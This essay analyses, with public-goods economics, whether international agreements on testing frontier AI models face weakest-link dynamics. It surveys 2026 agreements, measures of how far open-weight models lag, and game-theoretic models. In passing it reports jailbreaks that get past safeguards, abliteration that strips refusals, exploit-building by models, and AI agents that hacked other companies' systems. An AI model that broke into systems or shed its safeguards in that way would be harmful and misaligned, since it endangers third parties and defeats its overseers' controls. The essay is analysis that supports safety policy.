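# Weakest-link dynamics in international agreements on frontier AI model testing

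## Public goods, model testing and the agreements that exist

Weakest-link dynamics appear wherever a group shares a protection that is only as strong as its weakest part. The usual example is a sea wall, which protects the people behind it only up to the height of its lowest stretch, so raising a higher stretch adds no protection. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the idea is that if one country lets its developers release a powerful model untested, it may expose every other country to people who misuse that model, however carefully the others test their own. An agreement between states on testing would then depend far more on its most reluctant participant than on its most eager one.

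It is not yet clear whether the weakest-link picture fits frontier AI testing, and the answer determines which states an agreement needs and what it should ask of them. During 2026, more than twenty governments and most of the leading Western AI companies already signed at least one text about testing or auditing the most capable models, but no treaty on testing has resulted so far.

### Public goods and how contributions add up

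The sea wall is a public good because nobody can be kept from benefiting from it (non-excludability) and one party's benefit leaves no less for the others (non-rivalry). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples that lack one of these properties. Ocean fish stocks are open to every fleet, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest. A satellite network can serve an extra user at no loss to the others, but its owner can lock people out. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease have both properties. Because people benefit from public goods whether or not they contribute, each party is tempted to leave the contributing to others, and the group ends up with less than it wants.

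How bad this gets depends on how the separate contributions combine. The rule for combining them is called the aggregation rule (some economists write "aggregation technology" or "social composition function"). Economists long assumed that contributions simply add up, which is true of some goods. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions helps the climate equally whether Chile or Norway does it, so climate protection is a summation good. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer used the example of an island to show that many other goods do not work like this.

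A weakest-link good is one whose amount equals the smallest contribution. Protection from the sea is such a good on a low, round island whose inhabitants own it in wedges, each with a piece of the coast. There is no government, so each owner decides how high a dyke to build along his own shore, and if the sea gets in anywhere, it floods everybody. Suppose three owners build dykes of 3, 4 and 5 metres. The island is then safe only against surges of up to 3 metres. The top two metres of the tallest dyke protect nobody, and only the owner of the lowest dyke can make anyone safer.

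At the other extreme is the best-shot good, whose amount equals the largest single contribution. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of missile batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming warhead. One hit saves the city and the misses cost it nothing. Scientific discoveries often behave the same way, since a vaccine needs inventing only once. With $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the contributions and $X$ for the total, the rules are

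$$X = x_1 + \dots + x_n \ \text{(summation)}, \qquad X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n) \ \text{(weakest link)}, \qquad X = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n) \ \text{(best shot)}.$$

The three dykes would give totals of 12, 3 and 5.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions tend to fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, and by more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, I can't rely on my neighbour's high dyke, because a gap in mine floods us both. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

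Few real public goods depend only on the smallest contribution. If the island is large and the water takes time to spread, a surge that tops the lowest dyke does less damage when the other dykes hold than when they fail too. Economists call this a weaker-link good, because the smallest contribution matters most but the others still add something. A simple formula gives the lowest dyke a weight of 0.6, the middle one 0.3 and the highest 0.1, for a total of 3.5. An extra metre on the lowest dyke then adds 0.6, while an extra metre on the highest adds 0.1. The exact weights are arbitrary, but how steeply they fall off matters for policy. If they fall off steeply, the outcome depends almost entirely on the laggard, whereas a shallow fall-off lets a coalition of the willing achieve a good deal by itself.

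Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen researchers from Western and Chinese institutions including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Tsinghua University, treat the safety of advanced AI as a candidate for a global public good. They argue that markets supply too little of it because a developer bears the cost of safety work while the benefit spreads across borders. They distinguish the good from the tools that produce it. Nobody can be excluded from the benefit of a low risk of catastrophe, but a government can easily keep a test secret, and computing power and skilled staff are scarce like private goods. They also worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility lets the few developers and states with real leverage avoid accountability.

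They do discuss aggregation rules, but give each only a paragraph. Common standards for assessing safety go under "aggregate efforts", with the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals as the model. Breakthroughs such as better formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) go under the best-shot rule. The "weakest link" category covers basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI, by analogy with disease surveillance. This category is very broad, since nearly every country deploys AI but only a few can build a frontier model. They specify no payoffs there and don't predict which states would join, so most of the work of applying the rules to misuse remains to be done.

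### What a test before release measures

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Because that level keeps changing, several regulators have chosen a measurable criterion, the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOPs). According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, South Korea uses about $10^{26}$ operations as a reference point, a Chinese standards body has a special tier near the same level, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar one. The commentary presents a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for an international band of $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ operations combined with evidence of unusual capability. The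 group also proposes regular reviews of the band, which are needed because better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

How a developer releases a model matters as much as the model's size. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the US government forced Fable and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic, out of public access in June 2026 by applying export controls to them. No government could do that to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download, run and change them, and nobody can recall the copies. Whether the sea wall is the right analogy therefore depends heavily on how far the best open-weight models trail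 the best closed ones.

Catastrophic misuse here means mass harm that people cause with the help of a released model, through biological or chemical weapons or through large-scale attacks on computer systems such as those that run power grids. GCSP lists both dangers among four concerns that it says governments everywhere now share. The other two are mass manipulation and the loss of control over highly autonomous systems. Loss of control calls for testing at a different time, since a system could escape its operators inside the laboratory, before any release. GCSP overstates the consensus. Its evidence is that governments have written similar worries into quite different documents, which falls well short of agreeing on what to do.

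The first half of a pre-release test measures dangerous capability. Testers can measure this fairly directly for cyberattacks by having the model attack a simulated company network and seeing how far it gets. Biology is harder because the real experiment would be dangerous, so testers use substitutes such as difficult questions about laboratory work, or trials in which one group of novices attempts a harmless procedure with the model's help and another with only a search engine. The difference between the two groups' results is called the model's "uplift".

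The second half of the test measures safeguards. Testers act as attackers and try to get the model to give help it should refuse, a practice known as red-teaming. The results are a fair guide to what a malicious customer of a closed model would encounter, but they are much less useful for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, leaving the capabilities measured in the first half.

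A test that finds a dangerous capability is more informative than one that finds none. A model that breaks into the test network has the capability, but one that fails may lack it, or the testers may have had too little time or prompted the model badly. This is one reason the length of the testing period is worth contesting.

### What governments and companies had signed by December 2026

| Instrument | Who is in it | Testing before release | Legal force |
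|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | US government, and developers who volunteer | Yes: government access for up to 30 days | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission on the first list | Yes, and asks for it to be mandatory | Political statement |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | United States, China | An exchange of practices, on the American account | Understanding between the two leaders |
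| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Reported terms concern audits and internal controls | Voluntary |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | 9 governments, 9 companies | Common evaluation framework, with no fixed moment for the test | Political declaration |
| Network of national testing institutes, since 2024 | Public testing bodies of its members | Shared methods | No power over developers |

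None of these obliges a developer to test anything. The strongest language is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), whose text is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for the evaluators to do their job. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and see that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Although the first request calls testing "mandatory", it is addressed to companies, and the signatories do not promise to pass laws requiring it.

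The first list of signatories includes Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and remains open to other countries. Stanciuc (2026) noted a day later, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker his own global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

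Under the US executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, developers may voluntarily submit their most advanced models to the federal government for a security review before public release. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over fears for American competitiveness, and the final text cut the review from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Trump explained the delay by pointing to the American lead over China, and PBS quotes him as saying, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". GCSP adds that the order centres on cybersecurity and rules out compulsory licensing. Biological and chemical misuse is therefore not its main concern, at least on paper.

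How voluntary the scheme is in practice is disputed. The Center for American Progress argues that it amounts to licensing under another name after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, and the episode does suggest that a developer who declined the review would be taking a risk. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that they had not published it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US government would have to change it before American developers could take part in joint international testing.

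Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Declaration ties testing to a model's release. Trump published the accord on 29 September as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. His administration uses "super intelligence" simply to mean AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The six companies agreed to work with independent auditors who assess whether a system works as its designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from breaking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Both promises concern AI that strays from its makers' intentions, not people who deliberately ask a model for help with a weapon, though an auditor could also look at the safeguards against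 that. Duball describes the commitments as "morally binding" in the title of *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published on the Government of the Netherlands' website, deals more directly with misuse. Governments and companies undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk",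 which leaves them considerable discretion. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for deleting a model's refusals by editing its parameters, and the need to address it while preserving the benefits of open weights. Hugging Face, the main site from which people download such models, is among the signatories.

The declaration leaves standards to national authorities, each of which sets or recognises its own. States could therefore all honour it while doing very different amounts of testing, and under a minimum rule the lowest amount would be the effective level for everyone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the text lacks teeth. The declaration did draw in France, Japan and Britain, which were all missing from the Call's first list, along with Sierra Leone. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands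 and Norway signed both texts. The United States, China and India did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any agreement on frontier models, have promised each other only to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit in September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported from both governments' statements that they had announced a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet in November. The Chinese announcement describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and does not mention testing (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

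On the American side, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent raised testing on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). In May he had spoken of a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, which addresses misuse more directly than anything either government has announced since. A week after the November speech, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information on who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. After Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should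 involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). That agreement applies to armed forces and does not affect what companies may release.

National testing institutes, public bodies that evaluate models, do much of the technical work. In November 2024 ten founding members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) set up a network of these institutes. China was not a founder. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories want it to help make test methods and results comparable between countries. It can spread good practice, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model.

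Governments have made binding rules through their own laws rather than through international agreements. GCSP's examples include a California law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents and a New York law that requires them to do so within about 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. It is law in 27 countries and covers foreign developers who offer their models there. However, the European Commission has few ways to enforce it against a developer with no offices, customers or assets in Europe, and Europeans can still download any model weights that developer posts online.

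## Is misuse prevention a weakest-link problem?

Europe's inability to keep out foreign weights suggests a way to classify protection against any kind of misuse. Suppose the EU doubled the testing of its own developers' models while the country with the laxest rules changed nothing. If the risk to the world would stay the same, because attackers could get the same help from the lax country's models, protection is a weakest-link good. If the risk would fall by as much as if the lax country had made the extra effort itself, protection is a summation good. If it would fall by less than that, protection is a weaker-link good. If one country's effort could fully protect everybody, protection is a best-shot good.

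In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied these rules to computer systems that many people have to keep running, and noted that many real systems mix the rules. So does misuse prevention, and the answer to the test depends on how an attacker gets the dangerous help.

### How dangerous help gets out, and what limits it

An open-weight release is the clearest weakest-link case. Once one developer anywhere publishes a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, an attacker in any country can download it, no matter how many other developers withheld theirs. More testing in the other countries would not lower the world's risk from that capability.

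The damage from an open-weight release is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o, a closed model, excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Thousands of altered open models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. The risk to the rest of the world therefore depends on a country's worst release, however good its average one is.

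A closed model with lax access is a weak link only while that access lasts. Customers can sign up from abroad, so an attacker turned away by one service can try another, and protection depends mostly on the service that refuses least. But the developer can end access, and its government can force it to, as the US government did with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Until then, testing elsewhere won't help much.

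An agreement that covered only testing before release would not prevent theft. A thief can steal the weights of a thoroughly tested model, or of one that its developer never meant to release, and posting them online has the same result as an open-weight release. Preventing this depends on the security of every computer that holds a copy. The weak link may well be a country with excellent tests and mediocre security, since its models are the ones most worth stealing.

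Research on evaluation methods comes close to a best-shot good. If one institute works out a sound way to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, every other institute can use it, and reinventing it adds little. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on ExploitBench, which divides the building of an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) into milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, more than any earlier open model, and governments that had paid nothing for the work could read the result. The world can gain from such methods even if the lax country doesn't contribute to them. But somebody still has to apply them to that country's models before release, and that remains a weakest-link problem.

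Defences such as software patching are closer to summation, because each flaw fixed leaves attackers one fewer, whoever fixes it. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fixing those vulnerabilities protects everyone who runs the software, including people in countries that don't test AI models.

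However, a fix protects only those who have installed it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Patching matters most after an untested model is released, when it is one of the few protections left.

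### How the risks of several developers combine

Even for released models the strict weakest-link rule goes too far, because it treats every developer except the laxest as irrelevant. Careful developers make mistakes too. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the models of developer $i$ lead to a catastrophe in a given year, and suppose for now that the developers' risks are independent of one another. The world gets through the year only if it escapes a catastrophe from each of them, so the chance of at least one is

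$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Suppose four developers each have a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20 per cent risk. The chance that none of them causes one is $0.99^4 \times 0.80 = 0.768$, so $P$ is 23.2 per cent. If the riskiest developer halves its risk to 10 per cent, $P$ falls by 9.6 percentage points. If one of the other four halves its risk to 0.5 per cent, $P$ falls by only 0.4 points. Even if those four eliminated their risks, the chance of catastrophe would still be 20 per cent.

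If all five developers instead have a risk of 5 per cent each, $P$ is almost the same as before, at 22.6 per cent. No developer stands out, and halving any one of the risks lowers $P$ by 2.0 percentage points. If four of the five eliminated their risks, $P$ would drop to 5 per cent. A coalition of willing developers could then remove most of the risk without the fifth, which it could not do in the first case.

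The problem therefore behaves like a weakest link only when risk is uneven. The formula is not a minimum rule, and it is close to a sum when the individual risks are small. Cutting one percentage point from a developer's risk has a fairly similar effect wherever it happens, lowering $P$ by 0.96 points at the risky developer and 0.78 at a careful one. The risky developer matters much more because it has 20 points to cut and the others have one each, so an agreement that left it out would leave out most of the risk.

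Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because attackers can choose which model to use. If every attacker always moved to the model that was easiest to misuse, the world's risk would equal the largest single risk, which is 20 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. Halving just one of the five equal risks would not reduce the world's risk, so perfect switching produces a weakest-link problem even when the risks are equal. Real attackers probably switch easily between open models, which are free to download, and less easily between closed services that check who their customers are.

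Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the figures above are invented to show how the formula behaves. The limited indirect evidence suggests that real risks are uneven. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the difference is very large. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can do minimal evaluation and then openly release a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

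An open-weight developer can also lower its own risk by limiting what the model learns. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data, and that its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model it replaced scored 33 per cent. The removal made the release safer than it would otherwise have been, but the new weights still give anyone who has them far more hacking ability than the old ones did.

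### Which countries can be the weak link, and for how long

A country whose developers cannot build a dangerous model has a $p_i$ of zero, even if it has no testing institute and no rules on AI. This excludes most countries and makes the weakest-link category much narrower than the one Blomquist and colleagues drew. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, compared open and closed models in May 2026, the highest scorers came from American and Chinese organisations. According to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, at least seven Chinese developers make highly capable models and release them with open weights. American companies also publish strong open models, so the weak link need not be Chinese.

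Which countries' testing matters also changes over time, because open models reach the level of closed ones some months later. Suppose a closed American model becomes capable of something dangerous in January, and its developer tests it well and gives it strong safeguards. If open models are four to seven months behind, one of them will have the same capability between May and August, without reliable safeguards. More testing in the United States lowers the world's risk until then, because nobody else can supply the capability, but does very little afterwards. A careful country can therefore protect the world by itself for roughly as long as the lag lasts.

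The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The testers gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. They also tested the models in simulated company networks. One of these takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to do, and each model tried it ten times. The testers then matched each open model with the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from February. In the simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November.

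AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately, also in July, and agreed with AISI on cyber but found a longer lag in overall ability.

Other measurements use combined scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI compares models on its own general index. Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that it also compares them on a version restricted to cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high and the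 day the open model's weights came out.

| Measurement | Open models and yardstick | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open models released from January to September 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, CAISI's own set of tests | About 4 months on cyber, about 6 overall |
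| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, general index | 175 days when the weights came out, 177 days on 3 December |

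The figures disagree partly because they measure the lag at different times. The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out and grows until the next one arrives, which is why Raschka gives two numbers for Kimi. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is for the best open model in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Since the GLM-5.3 weights came out in August, the lag at release would have been more like four to six months, in line with AISI's range.

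It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months the following May. AISI tested again in December 2026 on harder simulated networks and concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June, though neither finished the hardest network. That lag of about five months in hacking is much longer than the two months Raschka found for the same model in general ability. Moonshot's removal of hacking material may explain part of the difference, but the two measurements are too different to be sure.

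All these measurements compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap between first building a capability and first publishing it is longer. Nearly all the work on dangerous capabilities concerns cyberattacks, but in August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, so there was hardly any lag on that test.

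### Whether open models add to the risk that already exists

Many defenders of open weights reject the idea that one country's untested release leaves every country exposed. They argue that a new model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond the search engines, closed models and many earlier open models that attackers already have. If a model only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere, its marginal risk is close to zero, and a country that lets its developers publish such models untested has not weakened anyone's protection.

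OpenAI reasoned this way before releasing gpt-oss. It trained the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that the resulting model was no more dangerous than existing open or closed models, and published the weights. OpenAI had some evidence for its view, since other leading open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well on the biology test.

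Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, makes the case for cyberattacks with more doubts. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the Mythos Preview weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached about the same ability and its weights had been public for over a month with little sign of the predicted disaster. Lambert expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble. After a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". One reason Lambert still supports it is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared. Another is that defenders have been putting more people and money into patching.

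Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defense when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and its CEO, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this claim overstated because attackers adapt faster. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

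One reply to the marginal-risk argument is that each release raises the baseline for the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. If a risk starts at 5 per cent and each of ten releases adds one percentage point, it ends at 15 per cent. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel make a similar complaint about gpt-oss in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They argue that OpenAI judged the model against a moving baseline, by its own rules and without outside oversight, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

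The moving baseline makes misuse prevention a weakest-link problem again. When every developer measures its model against what is already public, the laxest developer's last release becomes part of everyone's baseline. Once a careless company has published a dangerous model, a careful company that would have held back a similar one can correctly conclude, under the marginal test, that releasing it would add almost no risk. Careful developers' restraint therefore has no effect once the first dangerous model comes out.

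A second reply is that an open model trailing a closed one by five months seems to add little only if attackers can already use the closed one. If the closed model's safeguards hold, the open model may give attackers their first real access to that level of help. It can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

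The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 did not exceed it, yet it was the first model to give anyone who wanted it something close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The marginal-risk objection is strong for the tenth open model at a given capability level but weak for the first, which a testing agreement would most need to catch. Deciding what the agreement could reasonably require of open-weight developers is part of setting its minimum standard.

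### When the most optimistic developer decides for everyone

A developer who publishes a dangerous model need not be careless or greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group of conscientious people can produce the same result. In their model, several actors can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a discovery. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. If any one of them can act alone, the step happens whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it is worthwhile. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

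Their model gives the step a true value $V^*$, which is negative if it would do harm. Each actor sees $V^*$ plus a random error and acts if the sum looks positive. If $p$ is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of $N$ actors does so is $1-(1-p)^N$. This is the earlier risk formula with equal risks, except that $p$ is now the chance of an honest mistake. Suppose the harm is as large as the typical error in judging it (in their terms, $V^*=-1$ and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1). A single actor would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with seven, the number of Chinese developers counted in *Red Lines*, it is about 70 per cent. The average of the group's estimates would get more accurate as the group grew, but the outcome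 depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth.

Decisions about open weights have this structure. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company evidently took the danger seriously, but it alone decided that two weeks of work would be enough, on behalf of everyone whose software the model can attack.

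Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group as a whole no longer acts too often. Actors can follow it by pooling evidence before deciding. If they can't communicate, each can estimate what the step would be worth assuming that everyone else has considered it and judged it harmful, since only then does his own decision change anything. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but with two actors each should require at least 0.54, and with four at least 1, where 1 is again the size of a typical error. Similarly, if a developer has a powerful new model and several competitors have had a similar one for months without publishing the weights, that is some evidence against publishing.

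Developers don't fit the model perfectly. They earn money and prestige from releases, which biases them all towards optimism, so better information alone would not remove the bias. Their errors are also less independent than the model assumes, because they rely on many of the same benchmarks, so each additional developer adds less to the risk of a mistaken release. Some critics doubt the principle itself. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it, since people who acted without general consent have often been right. That is a fair warning against applying the principle to every disputed invention, but it has less force for open weights, because the harm from a mistaken release cannot be undone, while a developer that waits too long can still publish later.

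The curse also works in the other direction when an undertaking needs everybody's consent. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only once all signatories have ratified them, which one government can block if it wrongly thinks the treaty harmful. A testing agreement could run into both problems at once if the most optimistic developer decides what the public can download and whether there is an agreement depends on the most pessimistic government.

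## What states would do without an agreement

Without an agreement, each government still decides how much testing to require of its own developers. An agreement is worth having only if it improves on the levels they would choose. Economists work out these levels using a game in which each country sets its own, knowing that the others are doing the same. The players are the countries whose developers can build a dangerous model. All other countries share the protection that testing provides but can't lower it.

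### How much each country would test

Let $q_i$ be the amount of testing that country $i$ requires before release, on a scale where 0 means none and higher numbers mean longer and more searching tests. Everyone's protection, $Q$, is the smallest of these amounts. This strict minimum rule fits open-weight models best. The payoff of country $i$ is

$$\pi_i = b_i Q - \tfrac{1}{2} q_i^2, \qquad Q = \min(q_1, \dots, q_n).$$

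The number $b_i$ is what one unit of protection is worth to country $i$. It is high for a government that fears attacks on its hospitals and power grid, and low for one that thinks the danger is exaggerated. The second term is the cost of testing, including the delay to releases. Squaring makes each unit cost more than the one before, so the first costs 0.5, the second 1.5 and the third 2.5. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, analysed a more general version in which the benefits of protection can also level off as protection rises.

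Suppose the other countries matched whatever level of testing country $i$ chose. Extra testing would then bring it benefits at rate $b_i$ and costs at rate $q_i$, so it would stop where $q_i = b_i$. This is its going-alone level, the amount of testing it would choose if only its own interests counted.

A country's rivals may not match its going-alone level. Suppose a country with $b = 4$ has rivals that all test at 2. Testing at 4 would cost it 8 and testing at 2 would cost it 2, with the same protection either way, so it tests at 2. It would not go lower, because cutting to 1 would save 1.5 in costs and lose 4 in benefits. Every country therefore matches the lowest level among the others, unless that level is above its own going-alone level. In that case it tests at its going-alone level, which becomes the minimum.

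A weakest-link game can have many Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, showed that any common level from zero up to the lowest going-alone level is an equilibrium. Zero is included because a country that tests when nobody else does spends money and protects no one. Every country prefers the higher levels in this range to the lower ones, but they can still get stuck at a low level if each expects the others to do little.

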